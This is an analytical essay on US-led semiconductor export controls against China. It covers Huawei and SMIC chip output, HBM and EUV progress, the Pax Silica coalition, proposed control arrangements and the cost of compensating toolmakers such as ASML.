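SMIC makes Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, on a 7-nanometre-class process called N+3. SMIC cannot buy EUV machines, so it has to use multi-patterning on immersion DUV machines. N+3 fits about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. SMIC's next process should raise the density by only about 20%, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a roughly twofold advantage through 2030. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing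 efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made on N+3, which showed that density had continued to improve but a large efficiency gap remained.

SMIC also has to discard many of the dies it prints. Defects fall more or less at random across a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one. In the simplest model, the share of good dies is

e^(−AD),

where A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the average number of defects per square centimetre. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, contains two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 contains two of about 400. SMIC does not publish its defect rate. If it were 0.2, about 26% of the larger dies and 45% of the smaller ones would work. One wafer would then supply about 11 910Cs or 32 950s.

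Huawei's 910C is rated at about four-fifths of the processing power of Nvidia's H100 from 2022, and its newer 950 at only about half. A wafer of 950s would still provide almost twice as much computing power as a wafer of 910Cs, roughly 16 H100-equivalents compared with 8 or 9. This probably explains why the newer chip is weaker.

Another reason may be TSMC's role in the older chip. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire suggests that TSMC may have made most or even all of the dies in Huawei's earlier chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that the gap between the best Chinese and Western chips shrank from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold, with the 910C as China's leading chip. If TSMC made the dies, much of that progress came from Taiwan. Nvidia's B300 now has nearly seven times the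 peak performance of a 950, and Epoch AI expects a gap of about 17.5 times in 2027.

SMIC's limited capacity is a more immediate constraint than chip design, according to Liang and Li's *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that SMIC wants to increase its 7- and 5-nanometre output fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, and to reach 500,000 by 2030. The two-year goal implies a starting output of about 20,000 wafers a month.

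Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million 950 chips in 2026. At 32 chips per wafer, this would take fewer than 3,000 wafers a month, or about 6,000 if defects were twice as common. The remaining capacity has to cover phone processors and orders from the other chip designers, who could easily run short. Memory probably limits Huawei more than wafer capacity does.

### Memory

CXMT has sent samples of HBM3E memory to several Chinese chip designers. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* reported in October 2026 that only 20–30% of CXMT's HBM3E output was usable, compared with about 70% at SK hynix. CXMT planned to begin limited production within two months anyway, because its customers were short of memory. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like SK hynix's previous generation.

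One bad layer can spoil a stack, so if a manufacturer adds each layer successfully with probability *p*, a stack of 12 works with probability *p*¹². A yield of 25% implies that *p* is about 0.89, and a yield of 70% requires about 0.97. To get from 25% to 70%, CXMT would have to cut its failure rate per layer from about 11% to 3%. Some of that improvement can come with practice, but export controls limit CXMT's access to the best tools.

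In late November, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reported that no Chinese company could yet make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume. Huawei has therefore had to get it elsewhere. The unit counts in this table are Epoch AI's central estimates for 2026. The last column multiplies them by each chip's performance relative to an H100, about 0.79 for the 910C and 0.505 for the 950.

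| Chip | Units | Source of memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Probably low-power DRAM made in China | 379,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Samsung HBM stockpiled in 2024, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 121,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | | 880,000 |

About 43% of this computing power depends on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile this year. In 2027, Huawei will have to replace the 910C's contribution before its total output can grow.

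The supply of Chinese-made HBM is uncertain too. Tom's Hardware found no confirmed HBM production at XMC. If Huawei got no usable Chinese HBM in 2026, its total would fall to about 760,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei describes the 950PR's memory as its own HBM, but Epoch AI infers from the memory's low bandwidth and a photograph that it is closer to ordinary DRAM. The chip suits processing a prompt, which takes a lot of calculation, but is less suited to generating the answer, which requires repeatedly fetching the model's parameters from memory.

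### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's share is therefore

880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8%.

Other estimates differ mainly in how many chips they assume Huawei can make.

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei | Compared with | Huawei's output as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million chips | Nvidia, 5.9 million chips | Under 4%, at most 6% |
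| McGuire, median case | 1 million chips | Nvidia, 6.75 million chips | About 2% |
| McGuire, high case | 2 million chips | Nvidia, 6.75 million chips | 4–5% |
| Institute for Progress | 62,000–160,000 B300-equivalents | All US production, 6.89 million | 1–2% |

In a paper for the Hudson Institute, Feith cites the Institute for Progress figures. These figures compare Huawei with the United States as a whole, while the other figures leave out the AI chips that Google, AMD and other companies design.

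Early sales figures fit Epoch AI's estimate. The research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*. Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 more in the second half to reach 1.5 million, which is plausible because the 950DT arrives late in the year. Huawei says customers have installed more than 1,000 of its 910C "supernodes", according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). At 384 chips each, they would contain at least 384,000 910Cs.

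The Chinese total is larger, since Cambricon, MetaX and others also make AI chips. Global Times cites a TrendForce forecast that China's shipments of high-end AI chips will reach 5 million in 2026. If each chip matched a 950, they would provide about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's output. That is a generous upper bound, since many of the chips may be weaker and the forecast may include imports.

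Peak performance also overstates how well Huawei's chips handle training. McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100 in practice. Huawei compares better on work limited by memory. At Epoch AI's assumed prices of $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300, the two chips provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

All these figures are for one year's production, while Chung's estimate of a tenfold American advantage, made after the November 2025 truce, covers the chips each country already owned. China's stock includes years of legal imports and smuggled chips, so China is further behind in production than in chips owned. If it had to rely on its own factories, America's advantage would probably grow well beyond tenfold.

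In the earlier example, America has 100 units of compute and China has 10. To reach the two-year limit by the end of 2031, China would have to multiply its stock by 2 every year if America's grew by 50% a year, by 2.4 if America's doubled, and by 3.1 if America's tripled. Huawei's 2026 output would add about 44% to the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents that China had at the end of 2025.

Its output is not growing fast enough to close that gap. Huawei will nearly double its production from about 800,000 units in 2025, but the new chips are weaker, so the computing power it produces will rise by only about 40% if all the 2025 units were 910Cs. Huawei has brought its next training chip, the 960DT, forward to the first quarter of 2027 (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026). That is three quarters earlier than planned, but Huawei admits it cannot make enough chips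 to meet demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026).

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by 2028 as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, down from 73 times in 2026. But it also expects Nvidia to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte as Huawei, up from nearly three. Together, these gaps mean Huawei would produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia with Chinese HBM alone. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as China made would raise that to about 11%.

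### The machines already in China

Chinese companies already own enough scanners to make many more advanced processors. ASML's NXT:1980 machines can expose about 275 wafers an hour. Suppose a scanner averages 60% of that rate over a 720-hour month, and that each 7-nanometre-class wafer needs 60 immersion exposures. The scanner can then support

275 × 0.6 × 720 ÷ 60 ≈ 2,000 wafers a month.

SMIC would need about 50 immersion DUV scanners to reach its goal of 100,000 wafers, and China has more than 300 ASML DUV machines, probably mostly immersion models. The estimate of 50 depends on a rough assumption about the number of exposures, and a 5-nanometre-class process would need more exposures. Most of China's scanners are also already in use for memory and older chips, and SMIC would need many other tools. Even so, a ban on new scanners alone cannot be relied on to keep China's advanced output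 near its present level until 2031.

If SMIC used half of those 100,000 monthly wafers for chips like the 950, at 16 H100-equivalents per wafer, it would make processors with the computing power of nearly 10 million H100s a year, over 40% of Nvidia's output in 2026. Huawei could not sell them as competitive AI chips without enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so controlling HBM and the tools for making it matters more to the coalition than restricting further scanner sales.

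Chinese replacements for the scanners are at an early stage. By July 2026, Shanghai Aishengna had delivered its first five immersion machines, and chip factories had begun testing China's 28-nanometre system, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). In such tests, a factory checks whether a machine aligns layers accurately and runs for long periods without breaking down. The five test machines give Aishengna the production experience it needs to improve, but they are too few to replace the hundreds that ASML has sold to China.

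### The EUV prototype

In an EUV machine, a laser hits tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second and turns them into a plasma that emits the light. Almost every material absorbs this light, so the machine operates in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror reflects at most about 70% of the light. After 11 reflections, at most about 2% (0.7¹¹) remains, so the machine needs a very powerful source and nearly perfect mirrors.

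Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV lithography machine in early 2025. Former ASML engineers built it with parts from old ASML machines and restricted components from Nikon and Canon. It could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The Chinese government wants it to make working chips by 2028, though people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. They say it lags behind ASML's machines mainly because China cannot get optics like Zeiss's.

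China would still need years of development after producing a first working chip. A commercial EUV machine has to expose large numbers of wafers every day, align them to within about a nanometre, and keep tin debris from its light source off its mirrors. The chipmaker then has to adapt masks, photoresist and hundreds of other production steps to the new machine. ASML completed its first EUV prototype in 2001, but its customers did not sell chips made with EUV until 2019.

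The weak EUV light source built by Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, shows how much work remains. The company says its prototype produces more than 15 watts with about 90% Chinese components, but commercial machines need roughly 500 watts, according to ANI's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. At 15 watts, each exposure would take more than 30 times as long. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that the company seems to measure the light at the plasma, before some of it is lost in collection. ASML's supplier Cymer delivered up to 11 watts after those losses in early machines in 2012, and commercial chips followed seven years later.

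Experts disagree about how long China will take. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can build a viable machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that China publicises prototypes partly to persuade the coalition that its controls are pointless. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer, told Reuters that there was "no doubt this is technically feasible", since China can study machines that already work. China could well be faster than ASML was. But if the Shenzhen machine makes its first working chip in 2030, China will have only a year to build and install enough machines to affect its compute by the end of 2031.

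### Do controls speed up substitution?

The Chinese state press argues that American controls have strengthened China's chip industry. Global Times' *US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress* describes a cycle in which local demand gives Chinese chipmakers revenue for research. JawaPos' *Pembatasan Cip AS Tak Bendung Kemajuan AI Tiongkok* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia made a similar point in May 2025, saying the controls had given Chinese companies the energy and government support to move faster.

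Market share and profits are poor measures of how many chips China can make. Nvidia says it had 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. IDC put its share at 55% in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*, and at 34% in the first half of 2026. But a ban would reduce Nvidia's share even if Chinese companies made no more chips than before. CXMT earned 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, after a loss a year earlier, largely because a worldwide shortage had raised the price of ordinary DRAM.

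Beijing's push for its own chips began long before the October 2022 export controls, so those controls cannot have started it, though other foreign pressure could have. China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, and a year later its Made in China 2025 plan called for much greater self-sufficiency. By July 2022, TechInsights had found a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC. American restrictions on Huawei in 2019 and SMIC in 2020 may have contributed to this progress. China also began recruiting chip experts abroad in 2019, the year the Dutch withheld ASML's EUV licence.

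Patent data suggest that greater research effort does not necessarily make companies more productive. *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Pengfei Han, Wei Jiang and Danqing Mei, 2024) uses patents from the first two decades of the century to measure how separate Chinese and American technologies had become. In fields with more separation, China produced more patents, but its firms had lower productivity and market value. This is a correlation, and it mostly predates the AI chip controls. It is consistent with Clayton and colleagues' finding that Chinese firms responded to those controls by doing more research, which does not show that the research succeeded.

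Reuters' sources, who knew the EUV project well, said the controls had slowed China's progress towards self-sufficiency for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. Their view deserves some weight because people involved in a national effort have little reason to say that the other side's controls are working.

Chip quantities also suggest that the controls have slowed China so far. McGuire writes that Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue from China before the controls. If Chinese companies could buy 20% of Nvidia's 2026 output, they would get 4.6 million H100-equivalents, more than five times Huawei's entire output. So without the controls, China would have more computing power this year even if Huawei made no AI chips. This assumes that Beijing would let its companies buy freely, which it has not done with the H200.

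The controls have probably done more to speed up Chinese toolmaking. While Chinese factories could buy the best foreign machines, they had little reason to risk their output on untested domestic ones, so Chinese toolmakers had few chances to fix faults in their machines. What the toolmakers have learned under the controls will remain useful if the controls end. By keeping chips scarce in the 2020s, the coalition is therefore likely to face stronger Chinese toolmakers in the 2030s.

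### A seven-month lag in models

China trails the United States by much less in AI models than in chips. Epoch AI reported at the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Many of these models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them.

Training compute explains part of the difference. McGuire writes that the computing power behind the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a country whose largest run was a tenth the size of its rival's would be

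ln 10 ÷ ln 4.2 ≈ 1.6 years

behind. A lag of seven months corresponds to a run only 2.3 times smaller. A laboratory can get that close with far fewer chips overall if it devotes more of them to training its best model. Chinese laboratories also rent and smuggle American chips, so their models are not a fair test of what China could do with its own.

More efficient model designs also help Chinese laboratories. DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, has up to a trillion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them to process each word or part of a word, which cuts the computation to about 1/27 of what using all of them would require. But American laboratories use similar methods, so efficiency narrows the gap only when Chinese laboratories are better at it than American ones or when Americans copy their advances slowly.

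Chinese developers can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic competes with all three, and its account does not show how much the exchanges improved their models. Distillation reduces the trial and error needed to catch up, but it requires a stronger model to copy.

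The compute gap matters more once a model is ready for use. If America had ten times as much compute as China and each country devoted half of its chips to running equally good models, America could serve ten times as many requests or run ten times as many AI agents. Laboratories also need chips to test research ideas, and a lab with more chips can run more experiments at once. McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint. According to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Beijing is trying to get more out of its existing compute through a national network that pools computing power, much as a grid pools electricity.

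Foreign users can run China's open-weight models on their own chips, so Chinese laboratories need fewer chips to serve them. JPMorganChase describes China as betting that wide adoption and use in physical systems will matter more than having the best model, which is America's bet. But running AI in factories, robots and phone apps across China would also take a lot of computing power, so a shortage of chips limits this strategy too.

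## What arrangement could keep the members together?

Chinese factories will probably not close the compute gap on their own before the end of 2031, so the controls depend heavily on whether the suppliers keep refusing to sell. No treaty or committee requires them to refuse. The closest they have to such an arrangement is Pax Silica, an American-led group that the State Department launched in December 2025 to coordinate supply chains for AI and semiconductors.

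### Pax Silica a year on

The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed Pax Silica's founding declaration. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington think tank, lists 25 signatories by August 2026. Paraguay became the 26th in October, according to a State Department notice quoted in ABC Color's *Gobierno firma con EE.UU. ceder energía y tierras raras para centros IA* (2026). Paraguay can offer hydroelectric power and minerals, and many of the other newcomers also have resources or money, but they control no chokepoint in chipmaking.

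The six countries that do matter for chipmaking joined at different times, and Taiwan has not signed at all.

| Coalition member | Pax Silica Declaration | San Francisco Declaration, 15 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Japan, South Korea | December 2025 | Signed |
| Netherlands | 23 June 2026 | Not signed |
| Germany | 23 June 2026 | Not signed |
| Taiwan | Not signed; attends as an observer | Not signed |

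In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the signatories state aims on many subjects, from fibre-optic cables to fair competition. They come closest to export controls when they endorse working together on "the enforcement of our respective policies" restricting access to sensitive technologies. The word "respective" means that each government can keep its existing policy. The declaration does not name China, list any goods to control, set penalties or include rules on leaving. Before joining, the European Commission confirmed with the State Department that the declaration is not legally binding, Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* reports.

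The San Francisco Declaration, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), goes a little further. In it, ten governments define the technologies they want to protect to include goods, software, knowledge and means of production that would give a hostile power a military advantage or undue economic leverage. ASML's lithography machines easily fit that definition, but the governments did not promise to withhold them. They also proposed five working groups, on policy frameworks, AI adoption, supply-chain cooperation, secure logistics hubs, and security and resilience. None specifically covers export licensing, though the last could take it up.

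The ten signatories were also the first ten governments to join Pax Silica, and they signed at a retreat for founders. The Dutch and Germans may therefore have been absent because they weren't invited rather than because they objected. Even so, the Netherlands, the only country that makes EUV machines, had no part in defining what the group should protect.

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who created Pax Silica, does not present it as a control regime. At its June summit, he said that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction", and 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI opportunity (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026).

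Pax Silica is not a group of democracies either. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are monarchies, and Kazakhstan is an authoritarian republic. Kazakhstan and Singapore also belong to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a rival body that China promotes. This mix of members matters little for building mines and data centres, but governments that wanted to exchange intelligence about smugglers would have to keep it from some fellow members. Membership also doesn't earn much trust from American licensing officials. Singapore was a founding signatory, but BIS still put it on the November 2026 list of countries with a high risk of diversion.

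Access to American technology is a large part of what attracts countries to Pax Silica. The AI Diffusion Rule had put India in its second tier, where chips were available only under licence, but Pax Silica's members promise trusted partners access to the "full stack" of AI technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls this a reversal that Indian officials would welcome. But an offer of access cannot hold a coalition together if the US government can withdraw it overnight, as it did with Anthropic's models in June.

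### How Europe came in

The Netherlands took part in Pax Silica from the start as a "non-signing partner". Calcara and Meyers (2026), in *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, say it hesitated because the initiative was explicitly American-led and sidelined the EU. That obstacle disappeared when the EU joined. The EU, the Netherlands, Germany and Greece signed together in Washington, according to XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*.

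The Netherlands' signature on Pax Silica is poor evidence that it will accept tighter controls. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, used the trip to complain about the MATCH Act. Tom's Hardware's *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win* reports that he agreed that sensitive technology should be kept out of dangerous hands but warned that limits on servicing could harm Dutch security and companies. Five months later, his government called the bill's reach unacceptable.

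Newswav reports that Germany, Italy and the Netherlands wanted to join Pax Silica and present a united front towards Washington. France and several others asked whether membership would compromise the EU's autonomy over export controls and investment screening. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Euronews report that France saw an attempt to "colonize Europe".

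A common European position would give the Dutch more weight in these talks. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, a Spanish analysis, argues that a fragmented Europe is easier for Washington to manage and the lack of a coherent semiconductor policy weakens Europe's bargaining power. However, national governments still issue the licences, even with the EU's signature.

In January CEPA criticised Pax Silica for leaving out Taiwan, the Netherlands and Germany, and for vague commitments and unclear criteria for joining. The Netherlands and Germany have since signed, but the commitments are still vague. Taiwan's absence probably has more to do with its diplomatic status than with its policy, since most signatories do not recognise it as a state.

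### A small committee for equipment

Just Security proposes a successor to CoCom limited to the six countries in the coalition. They would control chipmaking equipment first and the rest of the supply chain later. The bill in Congress that would pursue this is the STRIDE Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in late April 2026. It would require the State Department to agree on a "shared set of objectives" with allies and align controls on equipment, materials, design software and skilled staff. The bill also covers photoresists, specialty gases and other chemical inputs, which American rules largely leave out.

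STRIDE would require American diplomats to seek agreement from allies, who could still refuse. Just Security suggests using trade deals as the inducement and the MATCH Act as the threat. The model for the inducement is the US–Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, which offers Taiwan better access to the American market and in return requires it to write the foreign direct product rule into its own export regulations. Such a deal also discourages members from leaving, because a government that dropped the controls would risk losing the trade terms. STRIDE was not among the three export-control bills reported as cleared for the defence package on 3 December, so the MATCH Act may become law before the inducement does.

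Adopting the controls in members' own laws would give companies such as ASML a legal advantage. China's decree of April 2026 punishes compliance with improper foreign jurisdiction. If a Dutch law required ASML to refuse a sale, the company would be obeying its own government, and Just Security argues that Beijing would lose its basis for invoking the decree. Beijing could still retaliate against the Netherlands in other ways, as it has against Japan.

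Just Security leaves open how the six would vote. If each member could veto the others' sales, as in CoCom, and the rule had covered AI chips in December 2025, the Netherlands could have blocked the H200 licences. A committee limited to equipment would have had no say over those licences, although they are what the Dutch complain about most. Starting with equipment makes agreement easier but leaves out chip sales, where the United States has been the least reliable member.

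### A transatlantic club

Calcara and Meyers, writing for the Brussels think tank CERRE, think a grand bargain on AI is unfeasible for now because American policy is unpredictable, EU governments have no common position on China, and Washington gives too little weight to its allies' interests. European leaders worry that the next deal between Washington and Beijing could change any part of American policy.

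They suggest that a "club" of the EU, the United States and other like-minded democracies could eventually run a joint industrial and economic security policy. In the meantime, they recommend regular talks to avoid surprises and joint planning for Chinese retaliation. They would start with legacy (mature-node) chips, because both sides want to stop Chinese producers from flooding that market.

Most EU countries supply nothing that China would struggle to replace, so a club this wide would add little to what the coalition can withhold from China. Its value would be in protecting the members whose exports are hard to replace. If the whole EU had agreed to respond together when China cut off Nexperia's chips, Beijing would have had to consider the risk of losing access to a much larger market. But a wider club also gives more governments a chance to object, and France has already shown that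 it would be wary.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Parties to the NPT may not export nuclear material or processing equipment to states that fail to meet the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Similarly, members of the Secure Chips Agreement would not export large quantities of the best AI chips to any state that an international AI agency had not found compliant with its safety and security standards.

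He would build the arrangement in four steps. Chipmakers and the largest buyers would first report every transfer to a registry, which could begin with just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Auditors would then randomly check that chips were at their registered locations, and hold the last recorded owner responsible for any that were missing. Next, members would require security features in the chips, such as location checks or limits on how many can work together. They would withhold chips from countries outside the system only as the last step.

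The chip industry suits such a scheme better than the nuclear industry does. Belfield notes that each item on the nuclear suppliers' dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. These chips are also only roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so the rules would not affect most chip trade.

A country that left the coalition would lose access to new chips. Belfield thinks this would hurt quickly, because AI chips go out of date within a few years and are hard to stockpile. This gives chip importers a good reason to stay, but the reason is weaker for the Netherlands, which knows that the other members could hardly cut off its data centres while TSMC depended on ASML. Lithography machines also stay useful much longer than chips, so machines sold to China during a brief Dutch departure could keep producing chips there for many years.

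Some of Belfield's evidence is out of date. In 2024 he described smuggling as relatively small and insignificant, but Epoch AI now estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025. The agreement would need the registry and audits early, because members couldn't rely on it to keep chips out of any country without them.

| | Small equipment committee | Transatlantic club | Secure Chips Agreement |
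|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Six governments, voting rule open | EU, US and partner governments, by negotiation | An international agency sets standards; members restrict exports |
| Who enforces | National licensing offices, with American law behind them | National authorities | National export law, with audits and inspections |
| Who pays | Exporters lose sales; Washington offers trade terms | Exporters lose sales; joint industrial policy could offset some losses | Exporters lose sales; members keep access to chips |
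| What a member loses by leaving | Trade terms, and control over its own licences | Joint planning and support | Supplies of new AI chips |

All three leave the exporters with most of the direct loss.

### What compensation would cost

ASML's Chinese business gives an idea of the sum involved. Its revenue in 2025 was €32.7 billion, and on the lower of the two published shares China provided 29.1% of it:

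€32.7 billion × 0.291 ≈ €9.5 billion.

If ASML lost all of this revenue, it would save the cost of building and servicing the machines but would still have to pay for research and overheads. The loss to cover is therefore close to the gross profit on these sales, which is about half of the revenue, or around €4.8 billion a year ($5.5 billion at $1.15 to the euro).

The same calculation for the five largest toolmakers uses their $38 billion of Chinese revenue in 2024. Spending on Nvidia's chips gives a rough minimum for AI capital spending. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026. At $40,000 each, they would cost about $236 billion, excluding buildings, power and other companies' chips.

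| | ASML | Five largest toolmakers |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue from China | $10.9 billion | $38 billion |
| Compensation at a 50% margin | $5.5 billion | $19 billion |
| Share of the coalition's $44 trillion output | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| Share of spending on Nvidia's chips | 2.3% | 8% |

These figures are high estimates. They assume that toolmakers lose the whole Chinese market, but the MATCH Act would leave some of it open. ASML estimates that it could lose 14–15% of its revenue, about half the amount used here. Just Security points out that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan now compete with Chinese buyers for ASML's machines, so ASML could redirect some of its blocked Chinese sales to them.

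Compensating ASML would cost the Netherlands about 0.4% of its national output every year if it paid alone, but each of the six countries would pay only about 0.01% if they shared the cost in proportion to their economies. A 2.3% levy on Nvidia's chips would also cover the full amount, and would place the cost on the companies that gain most from keeping China behind.

### Why nobody has offered to pay

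If members split the bill by economic size, the United States would pay about 70% of it. Congress would have to approve roughly $3.8 billion a year for Europe's largest technology company, which already has more orders than it can easily fill. American toolmakers have lost Chinese sales without compensation, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion on its H20 chip. These companies would reasonably ask to be compensated too, and paying all five toolmakers would more than triple the cost.

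The governments would also have to agree on how much ASML has lost, although nobody can observe the sales it would have made without the controls. China accounted for 36% of ASML's revenue in 2024, when some customers were stockpiling, and ASML expects about 20% in 2026. If total revenue is the same in 2025 and 2026, using 2025 as the base year would raise the compensation by nearly half, so ASML would have good reason to argue for the higher figure.

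A promise of yearly payments has the same weakness as a promise to keep the controls. A later Congress could stop the payments, and by then ASML's Chinese customers might have switched permanently to Shanghai Aishengna. A lump sum paid in advance would reassure ASML but leave the other governments with nothing to withhold if the Dutch later relaxed their licensing.

Paying ASML also does not protect the other companies that China can hurt. A fund for ASML would not have helped Volkswagen in the Nexperia dispute. Governments may find it easier to help in kind, with shared mineral stockpiles, lower tariffs or orders from new factories in allied countries, because voters see a stockpile as insurance for their own industry, while a payment to ASML looks like a gift to a foreign company or, for Dutch voters, to a very profitable one.

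### Chips as one layer of several

The arrangements above make sense only if controlling hardware is worth the trouble. Chatham House argues that hardware controls alone are not enough, because developers keep finding ways to get more from each chip and someone will eventually get around any single control. It recommends three further layers: thresholds on the compute used to train powerful models, limits on who may use a model and for which queries, and identity checks on cloud customers. Evading all three should be much harder than evading one.

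Two of these layers would help with problems that chip controls miss. Cloud checks would find Chinese companies that rent American chips, and limits on queries would make it harder to train a model on the answers of a stronger one. None of the layers reaches a Chinese laboratory that trains its own model on its own chips in China. Once such a laboratory publishes the model for download, limits on queries have no effect on it. The extra layers can therefore support hardware controls but would be a poor replacement for them.

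They also need at least as much cooperation. Chatham House warns that if countries act alone, each layer becomes a national regime and developers can exploit the gaps between them. It adds that American and Chinese cloud companies dominate the infrastructure, so the controls work only while Washington or Beijing wants them to. It proposes spreading data centres and AI services across like-minded states. That would make allies less dependent on Washington but also create more hosts to police.

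### Trading the controls for an agreement

The coalition could also offer to lift its controls in return for a promise from China. The current rules give China no way to earn access to advanced chips, but Belfield's proposed agreement would let any country buy them once inspectors had verified its safeguards. China might, for example, accept limits on its most dangerous training runs and open its largest data centres to inspection.

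Verification would take the longest to agree on. Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control for years, and the International Atomic Energy Agency took thirteen years from its founding to settle its model inspection agreement. Belfield proposes less intrusive methods, such as sending cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips to check whether they are busy without revealing anything about their work. He still expects any international agency to begin without China, because of mutual hostility, Chinese anger at the chip controls and Western fear of espionage.

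Supporters of controls can reply that China has no reason to accept inspectors unless it gets something it can't get any other way, so lifting the controls first, as a gesture of goodwill, would remove its main incentive to agree. The argument is sound, but this leverage can run out as China makes more of its own chips. Suppose access to foreign chips is worth 10 units to China today, the burdens of an agreement amount to 5, and Chinese factories replace a fifth of the remaining value of access each year. After three years, access is worth 10 × 0.8³ ≈ 5.1, and China would narrowly accept. After four years, it is worth 4.1, and China would refuse.

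Chinese factories are not currently replacing foreign chips nearly that fast. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in performance per chip to widen in 2027, so access to foreign chips may become more valuable to China for a while. That favours waiting, but a widening gap gives Beijing more reason to believe that Washington would never honour a deal to close it.

China could expel inspectors in a day, so the coalition's concessions should be just as easy to withdraw. Rented computing power would be a safer first concession than chips.

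The greater danger to the coalition is that Washington uses the leverage for something other than AI safety. It used the H20 to bargain over rare earths, and it delayed the Affiliates Rule in a bilateral deal after European carmakers had borne much of the cost of the dispute over it. Allies that give up sales to create this leverage will want a say in how Washington uses it, and none of the bills before Congress would give them one.
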